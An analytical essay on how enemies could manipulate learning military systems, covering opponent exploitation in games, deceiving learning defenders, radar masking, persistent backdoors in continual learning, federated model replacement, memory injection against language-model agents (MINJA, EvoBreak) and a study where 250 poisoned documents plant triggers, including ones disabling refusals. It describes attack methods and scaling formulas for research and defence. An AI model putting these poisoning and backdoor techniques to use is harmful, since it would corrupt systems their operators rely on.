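The poker program first assumes that an opponent takes each action at the equilibrium frequency, then revises that estimate as it watches the opponent play. Suppose the equilibrium raises half the time and the program gives this starting assumption as much weight as 20 observed hands. If the opponent doesn't raise in 20 hands, the estimate falls to 25%, and after 180 such hands it is 5%. The program then plays the best reply to the estimate. It won more than an approximate equilibrium did against several opponents, including entrants in a computer poker competition. But an opponent who deliberately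 avoids raising for 180 hands lowers the estimate as much as a timid player does.

Risking only past winnings is not a safe way to exploit an opponent. Ganzfried and Sandholm showed this with a player who is $50 ahead after 50 of 100 games and then takes risks that could cost at most $1 a game. The opponent may have been playing an equilibrium strategy all along and had bad luck. In 2011 the two researchers concluded that nobody could exploit an opponent and still guarantee the value of the game.

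*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) disproved an earlier claim by the same researchers. Jeary and Turrini explain how in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023). An opponent sometimes gives the player a "gift", meaning a move that would be a mistake even against an equilibrium strategy. The player can keep a running total of these gifts and risk no more than that total. Measuring gifts by expected results instead of actual winnings removes the effect of luck.

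The two-route game contains no gifts, since attacks on A and B are both worth 10/11, or about 0.91, against the random guard. If a third route C is worth 0.5, the equilibrium leaves it unguarded. An attack on C gives the defender a gift of about 0.41, because the enemy gains 0.5 instead of 0.91. After one such attack, the defender can safely guard C about 13% of the time and B the remaining 87%. If the enemy then attacks B, it gains 1.32 on average, which is the usual 0.91 plus the 0.41 it gave away. To guard C all the time, the defender would first have to save up the gifts from 23 attacks on C. Feigning therefore can't benefit the enemy on average, because its extra gain later is no more than what it gave up earlier.

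A safe system does worse against some real habits. If an enemy really did always attack A, the counting system would stop losing after ten attacks, but a safe system would keep losing 10/11 per attack indefinitely, because attacks on A are never gifts.

It also requires knowing the value of the game, which means knowing every option open to the enemy. The rules of poker define those options, but no rulebook lists them in war. Jeary and Turrini relax part of this requirement with a method that needs only an approximate equilibrium strategy and guarantees a result no worse than that strategy's worst case. They tested it on simplified poker in which players see the opponent's hidden cards after each hand, but a defender seldom sees the plans behind a raid.

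Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, report that methods for exploiting opponents are still often vulnerable to modelling errors and deceptive adversaries. They consider the older standard of safety too strict, because strategies in complex games are exploitable to some degree anyway, and propose a standard they call adaptation safety. Errors can also arise without deception. According to Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, existing methods may fail to find the true strategy of an opponent that never changes. According to *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, an agent can also become easier to exploit by fitting its behaviour too closely to one opponent.

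### Learners that come with a guarantee

The counting system fails partly because it isn't a no-regret learner. A learner's regret is its shortfall against the best single option, and a no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Over 1,100 attacks the counting system loses 2,000, while a guard fixed on B would have lost 1,000, and the gap grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

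A small change makes it one. Instead of switching the guard outright when the count crosses a line, the system can choose at random, with the odds shifting gradually as the record changes. With a well-tuned version of this method, called multiplicative weights, the enemy's expected gain in T attacks is at most

10T/11 + 10 √(T ln 2 / 2)

The guaranteed limit on losses is about 1,195 for 1,100 attacks and about 30 for 11 attacks. The counting system loses 20 in 11 attacks, so the guarantee is no help in a short campaign. The limit falls below the counting system's actual losses only after about 42 attacks.

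How far an enemy can manipulate a no-regret learner depends on the game and the type of learner. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, a player facing any no-regret learner can earn almost the Stackelberg value per round. This value is the most the player could earn by announcing a fixed random mix of actions and letting the other side choose its best reply. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) notes that the player can earn almost this much by playing the same mix every round.

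Deng and colleagues also found three conditions, any one of which stops the player from earning more than that in the long run:

- The two sides' payoffs always add up to the same number.
- The learner has only two options.
- The learner has no swap regret, meaning that it couldn't have done noticeably better by replacing one of its options with another in every round where it chose that option.

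The route game meets the first two, so the enemy can't beat 10/11 for long against any no-regret guard.

Many standard no-regret algorithms lack the swap-regret property. They are "mean-based", meaning that they almost always choose whatever has the best total so far. Deng and colleagues built a game with three options for the learner to show how a player can exploit them. Each cell gives the enemy's payoff, then the learner's:

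| Enemy's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The enemy's Stackelberg value, the most it can expect per round by committing to a fixed strategy that the learner knows and best responds to, is 0. Suppose the enemy plays Top for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds. Left scores slightly higher than Right for the learner, and Mid loses 1 every round, so the learner settles on Left and the enemy earns nothing. The enemy then switches to Bottom. Left soon falls behind and the learner moves to Right, which gives the enemy 2 per round. Mid would now stop the enemy and earn the learner 1 per round, but its total score starts 500 behind Right's and catches up only as the game ends, so the enemy finishes with nearly 1,000.

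The learner's regret is close to zero, since no single option would have done better over all 1,000 rounds. Its swap regret is large, because choosing Mid whenever it chose Right would have earned it almost 500 more. In military terms, the countermeasure the system later needed performed badly during the feigned phase, so the system kept avoiding it after the enemy's behaviour changed.

Designers can't count on constant-sum payoffs to protect a system, because two armies can both lose from a battle and seldom value a bridge or a radar equally. A system limited to two options would be of little use. The remaining protection is to use algorithms without swap regret, which designers can build from ordinary no-regret algorithms by a known method.

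An enemy facing several learners can be less sure of its gains. *Playing against no-regret players (2022)* describes a game in which a player exploiting two no-regret learners gets less than the Stackelberg value. The player can still secure a different benchmark, the value it would get if the learners coordinated their replies. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games (2025)* treats the exploiter as a learner too and measures how far its earnings fall short of the Stackelberg value.

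Another approach is to make the learner retaliate. The algorithm in DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, adapts to several classes of opponent but switches to a policy that enforces a fair share when it finds evidence of exploitation. This is meant to remove the opponent's incentive to exploit it. The approach makes most sense between parties who could both gain from cooperating, and two armies in battle rarely can.

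### Misleading a defender about what the enemy wants

Some defenders try to learn what the enemy values instead of counting its attacks. Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service use game-theoretic models of this kind to schedule security patrols. A defender that doesn't know how much an attacker values each target can try a series of patrol schedules, watch which target the attacker chooses each time, and work out the values from those choices.

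*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how an attacker can mislead a learning defender by imitating an attacker with different aims. In their example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender values each at 1, but the attacker values A at 3 and B at 1. A defender who knows this guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker can then expect to gain 3/4 from attacking either target, and the defender loses 1/4 on average when the attacker chooses A.

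Now the attacker acts throughout the learning period as if both targets were worth 1 to it, and the defender learns to split the guard equally. The attacker then attacks A. On average, it gains 3/2 and the defender loses 1/2. An attacker who really valued the targets equally might also have attacked A, so the defender can't tell that anything is wrong.

Gan and colleagues proved that this pattern is general in security games of this type. An attacker can always do best by leading the defender to the defender's maximin strategy, the one that minimises its losses against the worst possible attacker. A defender can compute that strategy from its own values alone, so it learns nothing useful. The harm is limited, though, because this defender ends up about where it would have been without learning, whereas the counting guard lost twice as much as a guard that ignored the enemy.

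The proposed remedy is for the defender to depart from the learned schedule. If it guards B 49% of the time instead of 50%, an attacker pretending to value both targets equally has to attack B, because attacking A would expose the lie. The attacker then gets about 1/2, less than the 3/4 it would get by being honest. More generally, the defender commits in advance to a policy that sets a guard schedule for each type of attacker it might appear to face, chosen so that an attacker gains nothing by lying.

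In tests by Gan and colleagues on random games with 50 targets, 10 guards and 100 types of attacker, the defender lost very little by ignoring the possibility that attackers were lying. When they added one more type, an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, all the others had a reason to imitate it. A defender who ignored lying then did much worse than one with the best policy, which sometimes prevented nearly all the losses that lying would have caused. An enemy in war can easily pass for this type of attacker, since people expect it to want whatever hurts them most.

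*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) showed that the deceiver can always compute the best false values, or nearly the best, in a much wider class of games. In these games, claiming interests exactly opposed to the defender's isn't always the best lie, as *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) points out. But finding the defender's best counter-policy in this wider class is NP-hard even approximately, so no known method does it quickly for large cases.

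### Inferring a radar's strategy, and hiding it

To time its strike on route B, an enemy needs some idea of how the guard moves, which it can get by provoking the system and watching. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019), by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, describes how to do this to a cognitive radar, which adjusts its waveform, beam and antenna to get the best performance within its limits. An aircraft manoeuvres deliberately and uses the radar's responses to test whether it is optimising its performance.

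The test comes from economics, where it detects whether a shopper's purchases fit any consistent set of preferences. In an invented radar example, a radar has 10 units of effort to divide between two aircraft, which can manoeuvre to change how much effort each unit of tracking quality takes. At first, each unit of quality takes 1 unit of effort for aircraft X and 2 for aircraft Y, and the radar chooses 2 units of quality for X and 4 for Y. Then the effort rates swap, and it chooses 4 for X and 2 for Y. Each time, it used all 10 units of effort on one combination when the other would have taken only 8. So it preferred each combination to the other, which no consistent optimiser would do. Had it chosen 4 for X and 3 for Y, and then the reverse, there would be no contradiction, and the observer could start to reconstruct what the radar was trying to achieve.

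Krishnamurthy and colleagues also developed statistical versions of the test for noisy observations and a method for choosing the next manoeuvre. They ended by asking how to design a smart radar that acts dumb, a question they took up in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022). In that paper, the radar deliberately departs from its best response so that its true strategy almost fails the consistency test. In numerical experiments, the radar largely hid its strategy with a small loss of performance.

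Masking is harder when the adversary knows about it, a case that the earlier *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition? (2021)* left for future work. Masking also hides only what the radar is optimising. If the radar updates a model of the aircraft's habits, the aircraft can still mislead it by displaying false habits, though with masking the aircraft will know less about when to exploit them.

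Defenders can also supply a false picture. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues, 2026) considers an intruder who eavesdrops on an industrial plant's control signals to build a model of the plant, and later uses the model to interfere undetected. The defender adds small distortions to the measurements that the intruder records. To choose them, it trains 30 neural networks of its own on clean signals and calculates which changes would most increase the networks' prediction errors. It alters the measurements only in the two seconds after the plant changes speed, when the signals are most informative.

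The researchers tested this on a simulated electric motor switching between two speeds. Against neural networks, the calculated errors typically produced worst-case mistakes 2.1 to 2.4 times as large as those from random noise of the same strength. Against a standard method that fits linear models, they were about 9 times as large. The neural network ratios are probably slightly too high, because the researchers excluded eight networks with extreme errors, all trained on random noise.

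The method suits decoys because false measurements could disrupt a working plant. The researchers gave the defender's networks the same architecture and training procedure as the intruder's. They warn that someone who averaged many speed changes could spot the repeated pattern. A force that knows an enemy system is studying it could likewise have a decoy unit display the habits that would most mislead that system.

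### What a feigned habit costs the enemy

Feigning a habit takes real forces. The enemy's ten attacks on route A each gain 1 because the guard is elsewhere. If each raid used up fuel, equipment and crews worth 1, a full cycle would still gain 9 after those losses. Against the random guard, the same raids would lose an average of 1/11 each, and the enemy would do better to stay at home. The learning system therefore makes a campaign worthwhile that otherwise wouldn't be. If each raid used up more than about 1.8, the deception would also be a net loss.

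The time that feigning takes can be a greater drawback. In the three-option game of Deng and colleagues, the enemy gains nothing for the first 500 rounds, and a shorter wait would also shorten the period in which it gains. If it feigns for only 100 rounds, Mid starts only 100 behind, and the learner finds the right countermeasure about 100 rounds after the switch. An enemy that feigns for a month and then loses the sector, or finds that the defender has reset the system, has wasted the month.

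Gan and colleagues left the attacker's losses during the learning period out of their analysis because they assumed that the defender learns quickly and then uses the result for a long time. In their example the loss is small. If the defender tries guarding A 60% of the time, the attacker would prefer to attack A, worth 1.2, but has to attack B, worth 0.6, to keep up the pretence. It loses 0.6 on that attack but later gains an extra 0.75 on every attack, so one later attack would more than make up for the loss. However, a defender that keeps trying new schedules could make the attacker take that loss repeatedly.

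Feigning also requires discipline across the whole force. If a local commander who doesn't know the plan raids route B while the guard is there, the raid gains nothing and adds one to the count of attacks on B. The enemy then needs ten more attacks on A before it can strike.

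## Hidden triggers, forgotten skills and poisoned updates shared between units

The effect of a feigned habit fades once the enemy drops it, and the height sensor recovers as long as ordinary traffic keeps arriving. An enemy would prefer damage that lasts after its aircraft leave and, ideally, goes unnoticed until the assault. Whether it can achieve this depends mostly on what the system learns next and how many other units receive the resulting update.

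### Whether later learning washes a trigger out

Neural networks that train on new data tend to lose older skills, because the updates overwrite the parameters those skills depend on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can erase planted triggers as well as skills.

Continual learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model learns one task after another, tries to prevent forgetting. One popular method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates how much each parameter mattered to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones:

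loss = (error on the new task) + λ Σ Iᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the previous task, Iᵢ is the parameter's estimated importance, and λ sets the strength of the protection.

The penalty protects a trigger too. Suppose a trigger depends on a single parameter, which the attacker has set to 1, and clean data from each later task gives an error of θ², which is lowest at 0. Without the penalty, the first task takes the parameter to 0 and removes the trigger. With λI = 9, the total θ² + 9(θ − 1)² is lowest at θ = 0.9. The next task takes the parameter to 0.81, and after five tasks it is still at 0.59. The numbers are invented, and real networks spread a trigger over many parameters, but making a system forget more slowly also makes it slower to lose whatever the enemy taught it.

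Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) exploited EWC in this way in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*. They trained a small network on five tasks in turn, each to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different order. The attacker marked 1% of the training images with a small grey square in one corner and labelled them all as 0, but never altered the training data of the first task, which was the target. After the attacker had poisoned all four later tasks, the network still recognised 98% of unmarked digits from the first task. When half the test images carried the square, accuracy fell to 69%, which implies that the network got only about 39% of the marked images right.

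Poisoning only the final task did much less. The network still got about 85% of the marked images right, so the trigger usually failed. When each task was instead to tell two digits apart, one poisoned task cut accuracy on marked images to about 54%, roughly what guessing would give. Umer and colleagues concluded that the attacker gains complete control of the model, but the results with shuffled digits don't support that claim for an attacker who reaches only one task.

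They also stated that the network would not forget the trigger over time, but their experiments couldn't show this because the attacker poisoned the last task in every scenario and no clean learning followed. Umer and Polikar (2022), in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, extended the attack to patterns too faint for people to see. They also attacked generative replay, in which the network rehearses old tasks on examples that a second network generates. Poisoning 1% of a single task's data could again be enough.

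Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three established kinds of trigger in an image network during the first of five tasks and then trained it on clean data. All three stopped working after two or three new tasks, as the network's attention moved from the trigger back to the object in the picture. Under one training method, the clean-label trigger, which is the kind an enemy in the field is best placed to plant, failed first, at the second task.

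Guo and colleagues then designed a trigger that keeps working as the network learns new tasks. They had found that some neurons hardly change during this learning. Over the later tasks, the weights of 200 neurons important to the first task moved by 0.05 on average, against 0.36 for 200 random neurons. Their attacker estimates which neurons matter most to the task whose training it controls, selects most of the top 2%, and adjusts only their weights while training on images that carry the trigger. Later training changes these neurons little because the network uses them for its legitimate tasks.

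Across six continual-learning methods, the trigger worked about 90% of the time on average and at least 82% of the time in every combination. A real orange ball also worked as a trigger, causing the network to mistake objects in Guo and colleagues' photographs for cats 82% to 86% of the time. Two published defences barely reduced the success rate once the researchers adapted the attack to evade them.

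This attacker has to control the training of at least one task or slip altered code into the training software. An enemy could do either through a supplier or an insider, but not by staging scenes in front of a sensor. Anything it plants from outside is more likely to fade as the system learns other things, though that may not matter much to an enemy that plans to attack within days.

### Destroying an old skill with new data

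An enemy can also attack a learning system by making it forget what it has learned. Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023) asked in *BrainWash* whether an attacker could design the data for a new task so that learning it makes a network forget earlier tasks. Their attacker has a copy of the network and the data for the new task, but has no data from earlier tasks and doesn't know which method the network uses to prevent forgetting.

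The attacker first runs the network in reverse, searching for images that strongly activate each of its old categories. These serve as stand-ins for the missing data. It then looks for small changes δ to the new images that do as much harm as possible:

maximise (error on old tasks after training on x + δ), with every change to a pixel smaller than ε

Solving this exactly would require simulating the network's entire training for every candidate δ, so the attacker instead simulates a single training step and improves δ gradually. The reconstructed images worked about as well as the real old data.

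Abbasi and colleagues distinguished a "reckless" attacker, who doesn't care how well the network learns the new task, from a "cautious" one, who tries to keep that accuracy up in case someone checks. They divided 100 categories of small photographs into ten tasks, poisoned the last, and measured how far accuracy on the other nine had fallen since the network first learned them. The figures below are in percentage points, for changes of up to 30% of the brightness range:

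| Method of preventing forgetting | No attack | Random noise | Cautious attacker | Reckless attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 5.2 | 12.2 | 24.7 | 29.1 |
| AFEC | 2.9 | 14.4 | 24.2 | 24.6 |
| ANCL | 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 30.4 |
| MAS | 1.8 | 9.6 | 22.8 | 17.9 |
| RWALK | 6.0 | 25.5 | 32.5 | 21.6 |

Random noise of the same strength accounts for a good part of the damage, and against RWALK it did more than the reckless attacker. The cautious attacker also lowered accuracy on the new task by 12 to 28 points, so a tester who checked only the new skill would probably have noticed. With changes a third as large, the cautious attacker added only about 1 to 10 points to the forgetting that would have happened without an attack.

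Protecting old skills more strongly by raising λ in EWC was a poor defence. It weakened the attack slightly but made the network considerably worse overall, because the network could no longer learn new tasks properly.

An enemy in the field would have almost none of this attacker's access to the system. It could obtain the network by capturing a unit, but it would then have to choose the system's next batch of training images and alter them pixel by pixel. In the main tests, the attacker altered every image of the new task.

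The "no attack" column suggests a cruder method that needs no access to the system. These networks lost some of their old skill just by learning something else, and RWALK lost 14 points on a harder set of photographs without any interference. An enemy could keep one type of vehicle out of sight for some weeks while the system trains on everything else, and then bring it back. Abbasi and colleagues did not test this, and a system with good protection against forgetting might lose very little. The enemy would also be unable to use the vehicle in the meantime.

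### How one unit's update can take over a shared model

A fleet that shares what it learns can also share damage. In federated learning, a server sends the current shared model G to a group of units. Each unit trains its own copy L on its own data and returns the difference between the two. The server adds up the differences and applies them:

G_new = G + (η/n) × [(L₁ − G) + (L₂ − G) + … + (L_m − G)]

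Here n is the number of units in the fleet, m is the number taking part in the round, and η sets how strongly the server applies their updates. When η = n/m, the new model is the plain average of the participating units' models.

Suppose ten units all take part and the server averages them, so that each update counts for a tenth. One parameter of the shared model stands at 2, and an enemy that has captured one unit wants it at 3. The other nine units' changes roughly cancel out, as they tend to once a model has settled down. If the captured unit reports a change of +1, the shared parameter moves only to 2.1. If it reports +10, the parameter moves to 3 and every unit in the fleet receives the enemy's value. In general, an attacker who wants the fleet to have a model X multiplies its own change by n/η:

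update to send = (n/η) × (X − G)

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) calls this model replacement. In its image test, 100 participants shared a model that sorted photographs into ten categories, and 10 participants took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they had a chosen feature, such as green paint, racing stripes or a striped wall behind them. After one participant sent a single update multiplied by 100, the shared model immediately misclassified almost all such cars and remained as accurate as before on everything else.

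The effect then declined as other participants trained on clean data. Triggers that resembled the others' data seemed to fade sooner, so green cars did not last as long as striped walls. In a separate test on predicting the next word, triggers planted early in training disappeared quickly, while those planted when the model had nearly finished learning tended to last. A fleet's model would normally have nearly finished learning by the time it reached the field.

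The server might detect an update a hundred times larger than the rest. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore let the attacker add a training penalty for anything the server's checks would flag, so that its model carries the trigger but looks ordinary. Some federated systems encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their sum, which protects the privacy of phone users but makes a false update impossible to trace. An armed force that owns all the units has less reason to hide their updates, and could inspect them or use robust averaging, which limits how far any one unit can shift the result.

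A captured unit is also useful to the enemy only while the server still accepts its updates. The enemy has to get into the learning software and send one before anyone reports the unit missing and the server blocks it.

A unit that has only seen a staged scene gives the enemy far less influence than a captured one, because it trains honestly and sends an update of ordinary size. The closest equivalent in the experiments is the baseline attack, in which the attacker poisoned participants' data but did not scale up their updates. Poisoning one participant in a single round failed to plant the trigger. Over repeated rounds, the baseline needed 20% of participants to match what scaling achieved with 1%. The baseline attacker could also write its own labels, so a staged scene would probably have even less effect.

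But 20% of a platoon with five vehicles is one vehicle. The enemy can also show the same scene to many units, which a hacker with one infected phone can't do. If six of the ten units watch similar decoys and each reports a change of +1, the shared parameter rises to 2.6 without any capture or scaling, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between units. Robust averaging wouldn't help either, because the misled units are the majority.

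In a later study, *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023), participants train a shared model to resist crafted inputs, and one of them replaces it with a version that lacks this resistance. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stays high, so the change would show only when an enemy used crafted inputs. The researchers acknowledged that an attacker was unlikely to have such a version already, and examined whether a few colluding participants could extract one. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in working systems, and notes that a trigger planted by a lone attacker may vanish over later rounds of training.

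### Federated learning in military trials

The best-documented military work on federated learning comes from Scaleout, a Swedish company. *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026), a Scaleout sales brochure, says the firm has tested its system in live exercises with real drone video and with training across several sites at once. The brochure names Sweden's defence procurement agency, FMV, and the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors in connection with battlefield use. Neither NATO nor the Swedish armed forces appears to have published results from the exercises.

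Outside sources confirm the interest. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) reports that NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, selected Scaleout in February 2025 for a project on federated learning for aerial reconnaissance. Andreas Hellander, the company's chief executive, said there that new threats "require models that can be adapted in real time". Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* describes Scaleout's partnership with the French firm AI Verse to keep improving drone-detection models in the field. *Validating a System Development Kit for edge federated learning*, from Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, lists a grant of about 4.9 million kronor for a project on the technology's scalability and cyber security, running from October 2023 to September 2026.

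Scaleout's brochure lists annotation as an on-site step between selecting the data and training on them. If people do the annotating, the system is closer to retraining between missions, near the front, than to a drone that teaches itself in flight. Retraining there would still leave less time to spot a staged scene, and analysts elsewhere cannot check raw video that never leaves the site.

The thesis *Improving resilience in federated learning against data poisoning and network disruption* lists false labels, noisy data, false location signals and attempts to overload the network as threats to drone swarms. An enemy can produce noisy data or false location signals from outside the swarm, but would generally need to capture a drone or get into the network to introduce false labels.

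### Agents that store their experience

A system with a frozen model can still learn through its stored records. An agent, a language model that uses other software to carry out tasks in several steps, may save a record of each finished task and look up similar records when the next task arrives.

The published attacks differ mainly in how the false record gets into the agent's memory. AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, inserts records directly, which requires the attacker to have write access. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) presents MINJA, an attack that any user of the agent can carry out. The attacker sends a request with an added instruction that leads the agent to write out misleading reasoning, which it then saves as its own experience. Over a series of requests, the attacker shortens the instruction until it is gone. The saved record then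 looks like that of an ordinary task, and the agent may retrieve it when someone else asks a similar question. The researchers report a high success rate across several agents.

*Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack called EvoBreak, which gives the agent several tasks. Each task is harmless on its own and leaves a harmless record, but the combination causes damage. A filter that judges records one at a time would flag none of them.

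An enemy in the field cannot write to the memory of a headquarters' agent or type requests to it without breaking into the network, but it can supply the events that the agent records. Suppose an agent helps analysts to interpret reports by retrieving the five most similar cases from a memory of 10,000. On five occasions the enemy moves bridging equipment up to a river and then takes it away again. The agent stores five true records that bridging equipment at this river led to nothing. When the equipment appears a sixth time, the agent may retrieve those five cases. The rest of its memory would then have no influence, even though the five make up only about 0.05% of it.

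This is the false habit again, which worked on human analysts long before there were agents. The difference is how little evidence the agent consults. This example also differs considerably from the experiments, since MINJA's attacker chooses the exact words of its requests, while the enemy at the river chooses only what a sensor or scout will report. A poisoned memory is easier to repair than a poisoned network, because a defender who identifies the bad records can delete them and leave the rest alone.

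### Why 250 documents can be enough

The ceiling on the height sensor depended on the enemy's share of the traffic, so more genuine traffic meant more protection. More genuine data doesn't give large language models the same protection against triggers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a trigger as models and their training data grow.

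Researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave each larger model proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a piece of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

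Souly and colleagues found the same when they further trained finished models to refuse harmful requests. An attacker needed about the same number of poisoned examples to make a trigger phrase switch off the refusals, whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples.

A likely reason is that the clean data never contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts what the poison teaches. With the height sensor, by contrast, every ordinary flight contradicted the enemy's flights. The result therefore applies to triggers and doesn't show that 250 flights could shift any sensor. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made the model switch from English to German, though how much depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether triggers planted during the initial training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant.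 They taught only simple behaviours and left open whether more complex ones would need more documents.

An enemy that can influence training data only through what sensors record can't insert documents into it. It could publish text on the public web for a model's makers to collect, but that is tampering before delivery, and the enemy would have to start well before they collect it. After delivery, the defender's own intelligence work may give the enemy a way in. If an army retrains a language model on intercepted messages, captured papers or posts from the enemy's side, the enemy has written the training text itself. Adding 250 documents to that text would be far easier for the enemy than flying 250 sorties.

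## What an enemy could manage on a real battlefield

In most published experiments, the attacker knows which system it is targeting, can supply data at any time and can see the results directly. An enemy in the field has to discover that a system learns, expose it to enough misleading scenes and get that data past the defender's checks. It then has to find out whether the system's behavior changed as intended, and attack before the effect disappears.

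### Finding out that a system learns, and how fast

An enemy can't tell from outside whether a radar is learning or running a frozen model. It could fly the same probe before and after a series of staged flights and see whether the radar's reaction changes, but the reaction might also change because a new crew has come on shift. If the model is frozen, the staged flights achieve nothing, and the enemy may not find out until its assault fails.

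The enemy also needs to know how fast the system learns. Suppose the enemy plans for the height sensor's usual weight of one tenth for each new track, but the makers have cut it to one twentieth. The first drone, at 2,000 metres, lowers the edge only to 1,950 metres, so the second drone, flying at 1,900 metres as planned, raises an alert.

An enemy that underestimates the learning rate will need a few more flights, but it can still succeed. If the weight really is one tenth and each drone flies only 50 metres lower than the last, the enemy needs 13 flights instead of ten to bring the average down to 2,000 metres, and none raises an alert. By the tenth flight the drone is about 300 metres inside the edge of the normal range, so the plan would still work if the sensor failed to record several flights. A patient enemy therefore needs only a rough idea of the learning rate.

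*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study by the American research institute RAND, measured how much less effective evasion attacks become when the attacker knows less about the system. It did not study poisoning. The network tested classified 73% of small photographs correctly. Crafted changes to the pixels cut this to 8% when the attacker had an exact copy of the network, and to 18% when the attacker had neither the training data nor the network's design and had to build a substitute. The gap may be this small because the photographs were so uniform that the substitute resembled the original.

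An enemy who wants to poison the training data also needs to know the update rule, which building a substitute classifier doesn't reveal. The enemy could learn the rule by capturing one unit and examining its software before the defender changed the settings on the others.

### Getting scenes recorded and past the checks

A system learns only from what it records, and its designers may limit it further to scenes on which different kinds of sensor agree. RAND's scenario uses cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decoy lorry is mistaken for a real one 60% of the time on camera, 50% on radar and 40% from its radio signals. If these errors are independent, all three happen together 12% of the time, so the enemy has to stage, on average, more than eight scenes for each one the system learns from.

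Sensors don't always err independently, though. Zhang and colleagues examined the March 2018 accident in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Two of the car's three types of sensor (laser scanner, radar and camera) failed to identify her correctly. The software changed its classification at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds, each time discarding its record of her previous movements. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a case that is unusual for one sensor can be unusual for another, so a majority vote among sensors can fail.

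The deception is easier with the drone at 2,100 metres, because the drone is exactly what it appears to be on every sensor. It also escapes human review. In RAND's scenario, people can look at only a small part of the incoming material, so they review the objects that the system reports as targets. They never see a staged scene that the system classes as ordinary traffic or clutter.

### Checking the lesson and using it in time

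The enemy can test whether the poisoning worked by flying a drone at the heights the system may have learned to accept. If nothing happens, the sensor may have accepted the drone, or the crew may be saving its missiles. Suppose the enemy thinks there is an even chance that the poisoning worked. A probe meets no reaction 95% of the time if it did and 40% of the time if it didn't. One unanswered probe then raises the enemy's confidence to 70%, and three raise it to 93%. The 93% figure assumes that the probes are independent, but a crew short of missiles will ignore all three drones for the same reason.

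The defender can exploit this uncertainty by holding fire. An enemy that mistakes this restraint for a blind spot will send its aircraft into a working defence.

The effect of staged flights also fades as the system learns from ordinary ones. With a weight of one tenth and 20 ordinary flights a day, a shift of 500 metres halves within about eight hours of the last staged flight. A system that learns more slowly takes more staged flights to poison but stays poisoned longer. With a weight of one two-hundredth, the enemy would need 200 flights instead of ten to move the average by a full radius, but the shift would take a week to halve.

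A reset removes the shift at once. If there is a 5% chance each day that the defender reinstalls the software, swaps the unit or reverts to an earlier version for any reason, a poisoning campaign has a 60% chance of lasting ten days and a 21% chance of lasting thirty.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a defender who notices an attack needs days to weeks to develop a fix and hours to distribute the new software. The time it takes to notice varies widely and depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. They point out that defenders are at a disadvantage against attacks that make a system miss things, because nothing appears on the screen.

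If an enemy had a 70% chance of completing each of the five steps, from discovering that the system learns to exploiting the result in time, it would succeed about once in six attempts. Those odds are too poor for planning one decisive assault. But if it tried separately in twenty sectors, it would have a better than 97% chance of at least one success, provided that a failure in one sector didn't warn the others. These figures are invented, but they show why the consequences of a failed attempt matter so much. On a busy front, a drone that raises an alert looks like any other drone, so a failed attempt may not reveal the manipulation.

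### Decoys, tyres and altered vehicles

Armies already manipulate what enemy sensors pick up. In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported, citing a Ukrainian official, that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian forces have painted outlines of aircraft on their airfields. They have also welded sheds over their tanks, mainly to protect them from drones, but the sheds also change a tank's outline.

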